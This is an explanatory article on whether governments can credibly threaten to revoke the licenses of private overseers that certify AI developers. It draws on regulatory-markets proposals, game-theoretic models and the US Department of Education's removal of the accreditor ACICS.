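# How credible is the threat to revoke a failing AI overseer's license?

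## What is an AI overseer's license, and why might a government hesitate to revoke it?

An AI overseer is a private body that audits, verifies or certifies companies developing artificial intelligence, under a license or designation from a government. The government decides which overseers are competent, checks their work, and can revoke the license of one that does it badly, but it does not inspect the developers itself. It might hesitate to revoke a license because the overseer's approvals depend on it, so revocation also leaves every developer that relied on that overseer without a valid approval.

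In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) imagines two developers, Company A and Company B, both certified by Private Regulator C, the most lenient overseer on the market. C oversees B's models poorly, and they cause a major harm, so the government revokes C's license. Both companies then lose the legal protection that came with their certification, even though A's models harmed nobody.

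Ball wants developers to lose their protection when their overseer loses its license. If they know this will happen, they have a reason to avoid careless overseers and should not compete to find the most lenient one. Ball admits that revocation is a blunt instrument and expects governments to use it only for serious misconduct.

If C had certified most of the industry, revoking its license would strip protection from dozens of companies, many of them blameless, and the remaining overseers could not responsibly vouch for models they had never examined. The government might well settle for a reprimand instead. If C's managers expect this, they have much less reason to be careful. Developers who expect it may even prefer C because its size protects them too, which is the reverse of what Ball intends.

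### Who pays, who chooses and who can remove whom

The best-known version of the arrangement is the "regulatory markets" proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI company that such a scheme would regulate. They released it as a preprint in December 2019, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield 2019), and expanded it into a law journal article, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2026).

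Their scheme has three levels. The government decides what results it wants and licenses overseers that can deliver them. The overseers write technical requirements, test for compliance and penalize developers that fall short. Each developer must sign a contract to become a client of a licensed overseer.

A developer chooses which licensed overseer to hire and pays it for its services. The overseer can withdraw its approval from the developer, and the government can remove the overseer. The developer cannot remove an overseer, but it can hire and pay a competitor instead.

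A company that hires its own examiner creates a conflict of interest. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to all such proposals on this ground and would rather make developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers stake their own capital on each judgment of risk. Hadfield and Clark concede that overseers might collude with their clients to cheat on the government's goals, but they answer that the government watches results and holds an effective threat to revoke the license. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, the nonprofit Fathom likewise argues that the power to grant and withdraw a license distinguishes accredited oversight from industry self-regulation. If the government would never withdraw a license, the arrangement moves back toward self-regulation.

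In Ball's plan, the overseer audits each developer once a year. If a developer breaks the standards, the overseer can withdraw its approval, which ends that developer's legal protection but doesn't affect the overseer's other clients. The government can revoke the overseer's license when the overseer itself has been negligent, for instance by ignoring a developer's violations. So a revocation will often follow an overseer's failure to withdraw an approval when it should have.

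A client's loss also depends on what the approval was worth. Ball's scheme is voluntary, and certification protects a developer from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. A developer that loses certification can keep selling its models, but at greater legal risk. Under Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets, developers must contract with an overseer. A developer that lost its overseer would have to find another quickly or break the law, unless the rules gave it a grace period in which its old status still counted while it looked for a new one. Making oversight compulsory therefore gives the government more control over developers but makes its threat to revoke an overseer's license harder to carry out.

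### Why use private overseers at all

Hadfield and Clark start from two failings in how governments have approached AI. They call one a technical deficit. Legislatures and agencies work slowly and struggle to turn a goal such as "safe" or "unbiased" into a test an engineer could run on a model. They think hiring more engineers into government would only partly help, because public agencies do not reward people for inventing tools or taking financial risks.

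Governments have mostly left the details of AI regulation to industry standards bodies. Hadfield and Clark call the result a democratic deficit, because the experts who write these standards mostly work for the companies that will adopt them. That was tolerable for riverboat steam boilers, since everyone agreed they should not explode. People agree less about when a hiring algorithm treats a group unfairly, and Hadfield and Clark think elected governments should answer for such choices.

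Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, government decides what outcome it wants, and private overseers compete to find ways of achieving it. Their example is biological weapons. A government would announce a date by which every developer of the most advanced models must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which deliberately attacks a model to find out what harm it can do. An expert group would license companies whose testing gives high confidence that a model will not help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. The group would then re-examine the license holders, frequently at first, and tighten its criteria as knowledge improved.

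Overseers in this market are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they protect the public, because the license already sets a standard for that. But the license can only maintain that standard while overseers believe they might lose it. If they don't believe this, they can compete for customers by being lenient.

By 2019, Clark and Hadfield had noted this difficulty with credit rating agencies, the firms that grade the riskiness of bonds. Financial rules had come to depend so deeply on the agencies' ratings that any threat to strip an agency of its approved status lost credibility. Clark and Hadfield told designers of AI oversight to pay close attention to whether a government could act on its threat.

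### What would make the threat realistic

Hadfield and Clark name several conditions. The government needs enough skill to judge an overseer's results. Several overseers must compete, perhaps with a limit on each one's market share. Clients must be able to switch overseers fairly easily.

In practice, a government needs the skill to notice a failure before it can punish one. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its safety certification to aircraft manufacturers' own staff before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2015 government investigation that found one inspector responsible for nearly 400 people doing work on the agency's behalf. In the 2014 fiscal year, the inspector reviewed the work of nine of them, or about 2 percent. An agency that checks so little will rarely have grounds to revoke a license.

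*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) puts the same point into a mathematical model of regulatory markets. Each overseer in the model decides whether to invest in good testing, which costs it 1 unit of profit and gives it a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe developer. An overseer that does not invest catches nobody. Developers see whether their overseer has invested before deciding whether to take risks.

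Bova and colleagues first let the government pay overseers a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch. This fails. Developers behave well around a good overseer, so it has nobody to catch and earns no bounty, and overseers learn to stop investing. The researchers then let the government pay every overseer a fee *g* for each developer and take it back if the overseer misses unsafe behavior. When developers respond to the overseer's quality, good testing now pays as long as

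*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²)

where *r*ₗ and *r*ₕ are the profits of a low-quality and a high-quality overseer before the fee, and *p*ₗ is the low-quality overseer's chance of catching an unsafe developer. With the model's values of 0, −1 and 0, the fee only has to exceed 1. Bova and colleagues set it at 1.2, and many overseers, though not all, invested in the situations where safety rules matter most.

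As Bova and colleagues say, the result depends on the government finding out what overseers missed. It also depends on the government always collecting the penalty, which in the model is a fee it takes back without harming the overseer's clients. Revoking a license, by contrast, would harm them. The model gives good grounds for thinking that overseers respond to penalties, but it doesn't test whether a government would impose one that hurts bystanders.

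Hadfield and Clark want competition among overseers mainly because it pushes them to invest in better methods, but competition also determines where clients can go after a revocation. If an overseer with a share *s* of all clients loses its license, the others must grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to absorb its clients. Hadfield and Clark imagine perhaps five or ten overseers for 1,000 companies. If there are ten of equal size, removing one means the other nine must each grow by about 11 percent. If there are five, the remaining four must each grow by 25 percent. If a single overseer holds 60 percent of the market, its competitors must grow by 150 percent, presumably quickly. A cap on market share would prevent that situation.

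However, a cap cannot create overseers where the market is too small to support them. The Medical Device Single Audit Program, which lets one private auditor check a manufacturer for several countries at once, had 14 auditing organizations and 2,711 participating manufacturers in August 2018. Hadfield and Clark accept that several competing overseers will struggle to survive if only two or three companies develop the type of AI they oversee.

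Clients may find it hard to switch overseers even when there are plenty to choose from. England and Wales have had something close to a regulatory market for lawyers since a 2007 law created the Legal Services Board, which approves the bodies that regulate legal professionals and can seek to cancel their approval. When Clark and Hadfield wrote, there were nine such bodies for individual lawyers, but each regulated by professional title, such as solicitor or barrister, and each title had its own training requirements. A solicitor who wanted a different regulator would more or less have to retrain. Clark and Hadfield blame this for the weak competition between the regulators. It would also make cancelling a large regulator's approval very disruptive.

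One proposal would require an AI overseer to hand over its test sets and results when a client leaves. This would speed up an ordinary switch between overseers, but it would help less after a revocation for careless testing, because the new overseer would have good reason to distrust the old results and start again.

Even if all these conditions hold, the government might not act. Hadfield and Clark say that their model cannot supply political will. They also describe in passing how clients can become an overseer's allies. In their example of an international market for overseers of facial recognition, one country refuses to license an overseer whose methods it distrusts. A company that already uses this overseer then lobbies the country to accept it, to avoid paying for a second one. Revoking an overseer's license would give all its clients the same motive at once.

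### Sanctions short of revocation

Hadfield and Clark write that governments could suspend or revoke a license, or attach conditions to it. Ball adds periodic re-licensing, which would also let them refuse to renew one. These sanctions put very different burdens on clients.

| Sanction | What the government does | What clients face |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Ends the overseer's status permanently | All of them need a new overseer |
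| Suspension | Stops the overseer's licensed work for a time, after which it may return | A wait or a switch, depending on whether existing approvals still count |
| Conditions on the license | Lets the overseer continue under limits, such as a ban on new clients or closer supervision | Little change for existing clients |
| Non-renewal | Lets the license expire at the end of its term and declines to grant another | The same search as after revocation, with a date they could see coming |

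Suspending a license or attaching conditions to it is easier than revoking it because it spares clients most of the disruption. For the same reason, a large overseer may find these partial sanctions easier to tolerate. Non-renewal is as final as revocation, but it can shift the burden of proof to the overseer. Under Ball's plan, the government must find negligence before it revokes a license mid-term. At renewal, it could instead ask the overseer to show that it deserves a new one.

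There is almost no record of governments revoking AI overseers' licenses. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write its procedures for suspending or terminating an overseer, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The evidence has to come from industries where authorities have relied on private overseers for much longer and have sometimes removed one, as the US government did with the college accreditor ACICS.

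## When does a threat to revoke deter, and when is it empty?

A threat to revoke an overseer's license deters the overseer only if it expects the public authority that granted the license to follow through. The authority makes that decision after the bad oversight has already happened. Game theorists analyze such problems by working backward from the last decision.

### Solving the game backwards

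The game has four steps:

1. The authority announces that it will revoke the license of any overseer that does its job badly.
2. The overseer decides how much effort to put into its testing. Careful testing costs more.
3. If the overseer has been careless, the authority may or may not find out.
4. If the authority finds out, it decides whether to revoke.

By step 4 the careless testing has already happened, and revocation cannot undo it. An authority that weighs only future consequences will revoke the license when the disruption this would cause is smaller than the harm the overseer would go on doing if it stayed.

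The overseer can make the same comparison at step 2, before it decides how hard to work. Suppose that careful testing costs it an extra *c* and that the license is worth *V*. The authority catches a careless overseer with probability *d*, and then revokes with probability *q*. If a careful overseer never gets into trouble, care pays when

*c* < *d* × *q* × *V*

Suppose careful testing costs an extra $2 million, the license is worth $20 million and the authority catches half of all careless overseers. The threat then works as long as the overseer expects revocation in more than 20 percent of the cases that come to light, so revocation doesn't have to be certain. But if *q* is zero, the right-hand side is also zero, no matter how good the inspectors are or how valuable the license is, and the announcement at step 1 has no effect.

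A threat is credible, in this sense, if the authority would still choose to carry it out at step 4. In some cases it would not, even though everyone would be better off if it had to. An authority that remains free to decide will then spare the overseer, and the overseer knows this. If the authority could bind itself in advance, overseers would be careful and it might never need to revoke a license. Economists use the term time inconsistency for cases like this, where the policy that is best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out.

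*Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), is the classic statement of this problem. One of its examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. Nobody would build there if people believed the government would never pay for dams and levees. But once the houses are built, it makes sense for the government to protect them, and people who foresee this build anyway.

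Their proof needs only two periods. Cut down to the overseer's effort *e*, the authority's later severity *p* and a measure of social welfare *S*, the best plan made in advance satisfies

∂*S*/∂*p* + (∂*S*/∂*e*) × (∂*e*/∂*p*) = 0

The product on the left is the value of deterrence, which is the extra effort a tougher policy brings about multiplied by what that effort is worth. By step 4 the overseer has already chosen its effort, so the product drops out and the authority solves only ∂*S*/∂*p* = 0. Competent, honest officials can correctly weigh every future consequence of their decision and still ignore its effect on the choices overseers made earlier, when they were guessing what the authority would do.

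Governments do sometimes resist the temptation, as with patents, Kydland and Prescott's second example. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it would be more efficient, yet few people would seriously propose abolishing each patent as soon as the inventor has finished work. The law fixes the term of protection beforehand, and governments generally stick to it. Kydland and Prescott similarly recommend simple rules, so that the public notices when officials depart from them, and a slow procedure for changing the rules, such as a two-year delay before a change takes effect.

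### How large is too large to remove?

Whether an authority faces this temptation depends on the two costs it compares at step 4, and the overseer's size affects them differently. The following illustration uses hypothetical numbers.

An overseer with 40 clients is found to be doing its job badly. Its rivals can together take on 2 new clients a month, which is their absorption capacity. Society suffers 1 unit of harm for each month a client has no overseer, and 0.2 units for each month a client stays under the failing one, because bad oversight is less harmful than none. If the authority does nothing, the failing overseer will keep its clients for 36 months, perhaps because its license then comes up for renewal.

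Doing nothing costs 40 × 36 × 0.2 = 288.

If the authority revokes immediately, all 40 clients lose their status on the same day. The rivals need 20 months to take them all, so the average client waits 10 months. That makes 400 client-months without an overseer, for a total loss of 400. In general, with *n* clients and rivals that can absorb *a* per month, the loss is *n*²/(2*a*), which here is 40²/(2 × 2). Immediate revocation is therefore worse than leaving the failing overseer in place, and an authority that considers only future losses will leave it there.

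The square in that formula matters a great deal. An overseer twice the size has twice as many clients, and they wait twice as long on average, so removing it causes four times the disruption. The harm from leaving it alone only doubles. Somewhere the two curves cross. With *T* for the months of inaction and *h* for the monthly harm per client under the failing overseer, revocation is the costlier choice when

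*n*²/(2*a*) > *n* × *T* × *h*, or *n* > 2 × *a* × *T* × *h*

With the assumed numbers, the threshold is 2 × 2 × 36 × 0.2 = 28.8, or about 29 clients. Above that size, the overseer is too big to decertify, at least by immediate revocation.

| Clients | Months to place them all | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of immediate revocation | Cost with a grace period long enough to place everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
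| 10 | 5 | 72 | 25 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 144 | 100 | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | 288 | 400 | 80 |
| 60 | 30 | 432 | 900 | 180 |

The threshold depends on how quickly rivals can take on clients, how long the authority expects the problem to last, and how bad the failure is. If rivals could take 4 clients a month, it would rise to about 58. If the authority expected the problem to resolve itself within a year, it would fall to about 10. The 40-client overseer would lose its license if its failings cost more than about 0.28 per client-month instead of 0.2. Size therefore protects a large overseer much more against punishment for mediocre work than against punishment for disastrous work. This is only somewhat reassuring, because mediocre work may lead to disasters.

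The last column of the table shows the effect of a grace period. With 20 months of grace, the same 400 client-months pass under the failing overseer instead of under no overseer, so the loss is 400 × 0.2 = 80, far below the 288 for doing nothing. With these numbers, a grace period of about four months is enough to make the loss from revocation smaller than the loss from inaction, which reverses the authority's choice. On paper, then, an authority can make its threat credible by changing what happens to clients, even if it has no more resolve than before.

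The model assumes, however, that clients start moving on the first day. If they all wait until the grace period ends, they spend 20 months under the failing overseer, at a cost of 160, and then join the same queue as under immediate revocation, at a cost of 400. The total of 560 is the worst result so far. When the deadline arrives with 40 clients still unplaced, the authority faces its original choice again and will want to extend the period. Clients who expect an extension have good reason to wait, so the grace period only postpones the time inconsistency.

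The model also leaves out clients that no rival will take. If rivals refuse 5 of the 40 clients, and those 5 have no overseer from month 20 to month 36, the loss from the planned transition roughly doubles, from 80 to 161. Some of this may not be a real loss, because a developer that rivals refuse for having dangerous systems probably ought to lose its approval.

The calculation also leaves out the effect on other overseers who are watching, which favors revocation. Revoking the 40-client overseer's license at once costs 112 more than doing nothing. That would be worthwhile if it had a better than 39 percent chance of preventing another failure of the same size, which would cost 288. An authority that expects to operate for decades might accept this, but an official who expects to move on in two years might not. Kydland and Prescott attribute the difficulty to the fact that nothing makes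 later policymakers consider how their decisions shape what people expected, and did, earlier.

### When several overseers fail at once

A market of small overseers can still have this problem, because the threshold applies to all the clients who need a new overseer at the same time, and they can come from more than one overseer. The cap on market share that Hadfield and Clark suggest would keep each overseer below the threshold, but the combined number of clients could still exceed it.

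Suppose three overseers with 15 clients each fail together. Removing any one of them alone would cause a loss of about 56, against 108 for leaving it in place, so the threat to revoke is credible against each one individually. Removing all three would put 45 clients in the queue and cause a loss of about 506, against 324 for doing nothing, so the threat to remove them all is not credible. In practice the gap would be wider, because the three could not take on each other's clients.

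Banking economists know this as the "too many to fail" problem. In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer argue that surviving banks can buy a few failed ones, but when many fail, the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of them. Banks that foresee this have a reason to herd, taking the same risks as their competitors so that if they fail, they fail together. The effect is stronger for small banks, whereas the better-known "too big to fail" problem mainly concerns large ones.

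Acharya and Yorulmazer's companion paper, *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* (2007), explains the mechanism. It assumes that surviving banks can buy failed ones only with their own recent profits. Up to a critical number of failures, these profits are enough, and the failed banks sell at full value. Beyond that number, the price drops with each further failure until outsiders who are worse at running banks find it worth buying. The regulator then intervenes to prevent sales to these outsiders. As evidence that real regulators behave this way, the paper cites a study of 33 banking crises between 1977 and 2002, which found that authorities usually arranged a private purchase or a similar solution when a single bank failed, but very rarely liquidated banks in system-wide crises.

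The parallel with AI overseers is loose, since an overseer's clients need competent staff and working tests more than they need cash. But overseers could still herd. If they all rely on the same test suite, they will all miss the same dangerous behavior, and each can point out that the others missed it too. Copying a competitor's methods is already cheap, and it would also be safe if overseers expected to be forgiven for failures they shared.

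Acharya and Yorulmazer's remedy also carries over fairly well. They propose that the regulator lend surviving banks the money to buy failed ones. After the failures, this costs society the same as a rescue. But the prospect of it gives banks a reason to avoid taking the same risks as their competitors, because a bank that survives while others fail stands to gain. For overseers, the equivalent would be to help the sound ones hire and expand when a rival loses its license. This would raise the absorption capacity *a* and reward the overseers that did their job properly.

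The threat can also deter when the authority will always give in to some extent, provided it can choose whom to help. The theoretical paper *Let the Worst One Fail* assumes a government that cannot commit to refusing banks money but can decide which banks receive it. If the government supports the best performers and closes or merges the worst, every bank has a reason not to come last. In the example with three failing overseers, the authority could credibly remove the worst one, at a cost of 56 against 108, and leave the other two with a warning. The mechanism still works well when banks differ in size or can only partly replace one another. But it requires an authority that can rank overseers by quality, and it does little to deter a single overseer with most of the market.

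### Why a lone drastic penalty stays unused

So far the authority has had only two options, revoking the license or doing nothing. In *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of their influential book on how regulators enforce rules, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) treat this lack of choice as the main source of the trouble. They observe that many agencies have no effective power except to suspend or withdraw a license. For example, taking a television station off the air is so drastic that politicians and the public will tolerate it only for the most extraordinary offenses. The station's owners know this, so the agency's demand that they cooperate "or else" carries little weight.

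They illustrate the gap with five offenses of rising seriousness, A to E, and a law that provides only two penalties, which the public thinks suitable for C and D. Offenses A and B go unpunished because both penalties seem excessive. Offense E gets a penalty that everyone considers too light. A company bold enough to commit E may even end up better off.

Their solution is the enforcement pyramid, a series of increasingly severe measures that the regulator works through one step at a time. In their main example, the regulator starts with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, prosecutes, suspends the license, and finally revokes it permanently. They draw it as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. Braithwaite summarizes the idea in *Responsive regulation*, writing that regulators should presume in favor of gentler methods until these fail,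 while letting everyone see that they can escalate.

The pyramid also discourages stalling. A company that can negotiate over its punishment often gains by holding out, since delay postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. Holding out becomes less attractive if every refusal brings a harsher penalty.

When the pyramid is applied to overseers, a lower rung can also make the top one, revocation, easier to use. Ayres and Braithwaite had no occasion to discuss this advantage, because they had in mind regulators of nursing homes, mines and factories, where the lower rungs mainly put pressure on the offender. If the 40-client overseer were ordered to hand over 12 clients, the transfer would take six months, since rivals can absorb only 2 a month. It would leave the overseer with 28 clients, just under the threshold of 29, so an authority that could not credibly threaten revocation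 in January could do so in July. A ban on new clients would also help, but more slowly.

A large overseer may still find milder sanctions easy to tolerate, so revocation has to remain a real possibility. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that without it, a regulator's attempts at persuasion before imposing sanctions are less likely to succeed.

The law could instead try to solve the problem, in the spirit of Kydland and Prescott, by making revocation automatic once the authority finds serious negligence. But Ayres and Braithwaite note that where the law requires prison for drunk driving, many police officers decline to make the arrest. Officials who fear the consequences of removing a large overseer could likewise avoid finding negligence. A mandatory rule probably helps most when someone other than the authority can establish the facts that trigger it.

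### What a penalty in money can do

In the model by Bova and colleagues, the government takes back its fee from overseers that miss unsafe behavior. Because this penalty is money, the model allows a closer look at a sanction less severe than revocation.

The model has two groups of players, 50 overseers and 50 developers. Developers compete to be first with a new AI capability, and skipping safety work makes them faster but risks a disaster. Each developer is always safe, never safe, or safe only when it sees that its overseer has invested in good testing. An overseer that catches an unsafe developer slows it to half the pace of a safe one. Players mostly copy others who are doing better, rather than calculating a perfect strategy, and very occasionally try something new. Bova and colleagues work out how much time the system spends in each combination of behaviors.

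The analysis focuses on the "dilemma zone", the range of conditions where society would prefer developers to be safe but developers left to themselves would not be. In this zone the fee leads many developers to behave safely, and social welfare jumps once the fee exceeds the cost of good testing. If the fee goes much higher, welfare declines again, because overseers keep slowing developers down where society would rather let them take risks. A government inspectorate with the same detection rate would stop all unsafe behavior in the dilemma zone, but it would also cause far more of this overregulation.

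In the model, the government is not a player and always collects its penalty, so the model covers steps 2 and 3 of the game and assumes step 4.

Suppose the government takes back the fee after a miss only with probability *q*. If developers respond to their overseer's quality, and a careless overseer catches nobody, then an overseer gains from investing in good testing roughly when *g* × *q* is greater than 1, where *g* is the fee and 1 is the cost of good testing. At the fee of 1.2 that Bova and colleagues use, the government has to take back the fee more than 83 percent of the time. If it does so only half the time, the fee must exceed 2.

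When money is at stake, a government can make up for weak enforcement by increasing the amount. This is harder with a license, because its value, *V*, rises with the number of clients the overseer has, and beyond the threshold those same clients reduce the chance of revocation, *q*, to nearly zero.

In the model, punishing overseers for every miss can also discourage them from investing in care. Where developers behave unsafely no matter who oversees them, a careful overseer, which catches an unsafe developer 60 percent of the time, keeps its fee in only 36 percent of cases (0.6 squared). Its expected payoff is −1 + 1.2 × 0.36, or about −0.57, while an overseer that does nothing gets zero, so overseers in that position stop investing. The simple condition at the start of this section assumes that careful overseers escape the penalty, but a penalty encourages care only to the extent that they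 do. This is a reason to revoke a license for negligence rather than for bad results alone.

Bova and colleagues add that few firms may want to enter a business in which one missed failure could ruin them. If a harsh regime does keep firms away, the market ends up with fewer overseers, less absorption capacity and a lower threshold, which makes the threat to revoke harder to carry out.

### Reading a record of few revocations

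The fact that an authority has almost never revoked a license doesn't show that its threat to do so is empty, because a threat that works perfectly is never carried out either.

Imagine two authorities that each supervise 20 overseers for ten years and revoke no licenses. Under the first, every overseer is careful because it is sure it would be removed otherwise. Under the second, five overseers fail badly and carry on even though the authority knows. Both authorities have the same revocation record, so only the five known failures distinguish them.

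In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, Braithwaite and a colleague found a group that never or hardly ever used their enormous powers. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could close stations by revoking their licenses. Commentators described the tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns" and suggested that their great powers might allow them to be so gentle. But they also acknowledged that the data could not measure how effective the agencies were, and an agency that had simply given up could have the same record.

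This suggestion is in some tension with their point about television licenses, since the Broadcasting Tribunal appears to be a case of both. Deterrence seems to depend on what companies believe. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on a study of British water pollution inspectors, who had only trivial fines available and got results by making prosecution sound inevitable and humiliating. One famous case in which an agency forced a powerful company to submit might sustain its authority for years. But the agency might lose that authority very quickly if it tried to use a great power for the first time and had to back down.

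A better measure is the share of known, serious failures that led to revocation. That share need not be close to 100 percent. In the example with the $20 million license, one revocation for every four known failures would have been enough to deter. A run of known failures with no revocations would be strong evidence that the threat is empty.

Even this measure can mislead. An authority that inspects few overseers will know of few failures, so its record will look better than it should. Some failures deserve only a fine or a suspension, and in those cases leaving the license in place is good judgment. An overseer that expects revocation may give up its license voluntarily, in which case the threat has worked but no revocation is counted. It also matters what the authority knew at the time, not what an inquiry established years later.

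Comparing large and small overseers avoids some of these difficulties. If an authority removes small overseers but spares large ones after similarly grave failures, size is probably the reason, since poor inspection or general leniency would not easily explain the difference. The worked example suggests that a large overseer would still be at real risk if its rivals had plenty of spare capacity, if its clients could keep their status while they moved, or if its failure were so bad that leaving it in place would do more harm than the queue.

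## What happened when the United States removed a large college accreditor?

In December 2016, the US Department of Education withdrew its recognition of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), a private body that approved more than 200 mostly for-profit colleges. It restored recognition in 2018 and withdrew it for good in August 2022. The case is a fairly direct test of whether a government will carry out its threat against a large overseer, because ACICS's failures were serious and its colleges could keep their status for up to 18 months while they looked for a new accreditor.

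### Why colleges depended on ACICS

A US college can accept federal student grants and loans only if it is approved by an accreditor that the Department of Education recognizes. Most for-profit colleges get most of their revenue from this aid. Colleges that lose their accreditation, and federal aid with it, often close or shrink drastically, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Education's Withdrawal of Its Recognition of ACICS*.

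ACICS was founded in 1912 and specialized in colleges that taught professional, technical and occupational subjects (ACEI, 2016). Many of its board members were executives of for-profit colleges, the kind of company it inspected.

The department must re-examine every accreditor at least once every five years. Its staff write a recommendation, an advisory committee hears testimony and votes, and a senior official decides. An accreditor that loses can appeal to the Secretary of Education and then go to court. ACICS eventually went through all of these steps.

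### Corinthian, ITT and the honor roll

Much of the public case against ACICS came from Ben Miller of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that wanted the department to remove it. In *ACICS Must Go*, Miller (2016) counted 17 ACICS-approved colleges or companies that had faced state or federal investigations, lawsuits or settlements. Most of these cases had produced no finding or admission of fault, although the owner of one college had pleaded guilty to stealing federal student aid. The 17 had together received more than $5.7 billion in federal aid over three years, or 52 percent of all federal aid to ACICS colleges. Between 2010 and 2015, ACICS named campuses of 12 of these companies to its honor roll a total of 90 times.

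The best-known of them was Corinthian Colleges. ACICS renewed its approval of several Corinthian campuses in 2013, a few months before the department began demanding more evidence for the company's job placement rates. In mid-2014, the department started a process that forced Corinthian to wind down. About five months later, ACICS put two Corinthian campuses on its honor roll. The department and California's attorney general found repeated cases of falsified placement rates. ACICS's director, Albert Gray, still told a Senate committee that ACICS had found no evidence that Corinthian lied to its students, and denied that its oversight of Corinthian had been a mistake.

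A federal consumer agency began investigating Corinthian and another large chain, ITT Technical Institute, in 2013. ACICS found no major problems in its reviews of either, according to Fortune's *This Watchdog of For-Profit Colleges Is in Danger of Getting Shut Down* (2016). ITT closed in September 2016, after the department barred it from enrolling new students with federal aid.

ACICS's methods help explain how it missed so much. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, obtained the report from a 2014 inspection of Westwood College. Two years before the inspection, Westwood's owner had settled a Colorado lawsuit over misleading students. The report consisted of 71 pages of yes-or-no questions and short answers. The inspectors concluded that Westwood recruited students ethically after its director of admissions described the process to them.

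The department had been slow to act on ACICS's weaknesses. Its advisory committee found several problems in 2011 and called ACICS back in 2013, after which ACICS received another three years of recognition. Much of the evidence later used against ACICS came from state attorneys general and federal investigators who were looking into the colleges rather than their accreditor.

### The decision of 2016

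ACICS's recognition came up for renewal in June 2016. Some experts doubted that the department would dare to end it. Even Miller, who was campaigning for removal, told the Associated Press that the fear of ACICS being "too big to fail" was "the only thing saving it right now."

The worry was reasonable. The Congressional Research Service estimated that about 900 college locations with roughly 600,000 students could lose federal aid. Department officials guessed that only five or six of the 37 recognized accreditors could feasibly take on these colleges, and that the weaker colleges might not find a new one in time.

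The department removed ACICS anyway. Its staff found that ACICS failed 21 of the criteria for recognition, and the advisory committee voted 10 to 3 to remove it. A senior official agreed in September, and Secretary John King rejected ACICS's appeal on December 12 (U.S. Department of Education, 2021).

ACICS had asked for time to reform. Its president had resigned in April 2016, and it had promised more accurate data, better training for inspectors, an ethics board and a halt to accrediting new colleges. The rules allowed the department to give an accreditor up to 12 months if the accreditor could meet the criteria by then. ACICS later complained that accreditors seeking renewal had broken the rules in 70 cases since 2010, and that staff and the committee had recommended extra time in all but one. King concluded that 12 months would not be enough, partly because of ACICS's track record.

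ACICS's interim president, Roger Williams, predicted that removal would do "immediate and meaningful harm" to hundreds of thousands of students. King answered, as Hackett reported at the time, that applying the criteria properly served students best and that the law required it. He chose removal knowing how disruptive it might be, and a threat to remove an accreditor is credible only if the regulator is willing to do that.

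It helped that ACICS was up for renewal, so the department did not have to open a case against it in the middle of its term. ACICS had to show that it deserved renewal, and the department had to make some decision.

ACICS sued three days later and asked the court to suspend the decision during the case. In February 2017, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused. It found that ACICS had not shown that it was likely to win or that it would suffer irreparable harm, and that the public interest weighed against a suspension. ACICS stayed derecognized, and its colleges had to keep looking for a new accreditor.

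### How ACICS got its recognition back

The department lost the lawsuit because of how it had handled a set of documents. In March 2016, its staff sent ACICS two groups of questions. ACICS answered the first group, about colleges under investigation, within the month allowed. The second group was about ACICS's own standards and how it applied them. The staff extended that deadline to mid-May and told ACICS to expect further discussion at the committee's fall meeting.

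ACICS delivered about 36,000 pages in May. By then the staff had decided to review the pages separately from the renewal. The staff went ahead with the June hearing, and neither they nor King ever considered the pages.

On March 23, 2018, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the department had acted unlawfully by not considering the documents, which it had requested and called important. The law required it to consider all relevant information it had. Walton also faulted King for not addressing evidence about ACICS's checks on job placement data. ACICS had reported that problems with this data fell from 3,000 in 2011 to 150 in 2015, which, if accurate, weakened King's finding that it had made too little progress.

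Walton sent the case back to the department for a new decision, without deciding whether ACICS was a competent accreditor. He rejected ACICS's complaint that politics had tainted the process. The department's own inspector general later found that the 2016 review had not followed all the rules, as ACICS had claimed.

By then the administration had changed. Eleven days after the ruling, Secretary Betsy DeVos restored ACICS's recognition, retroactive to December 2016, reasoning that there was no longer a final decision to end it. The colleges no longer had to find a new accreditor by June 12, 2018.

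Career staff at the department had meanwhile been reviewing a separate application, which ACICS had filed in case it lost the lawsuit. In a draft report, they concluded that ACICS failed to meet nearly 60 federal regulations, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Education Dept. Report Says No to a For-Profit Accreditor* (2018). ACICS said the draft contained many errors. DeVos had already halted that application, and her review did not take the findings into account.

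A senior official then recommended keeping ACICS. The recommendation initially listed nine other accreditors as supporting ACICS. The House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Scott Statement on Material Errors in Education Department's Recommendation* called this a substantive error, not an editing mistake as claimed, and the department issued a corrected version. In November 2018, DeVos found that ACICS met all the criteria except two, on the competence of its representatives and on conflicts of interest. She gave it 12 months to meet those two and ordered extra monitoring on four other criteria.

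### The second removal

ACICS did not manage it. By early 2020, the department had four open inquiries into ACICS. One examined whether the accreditor had enough money and staff to do its work. Another began after USA Today reported that it could find no students or faculty at Reagan National University, a South Dakota college that ACICS had accredited.

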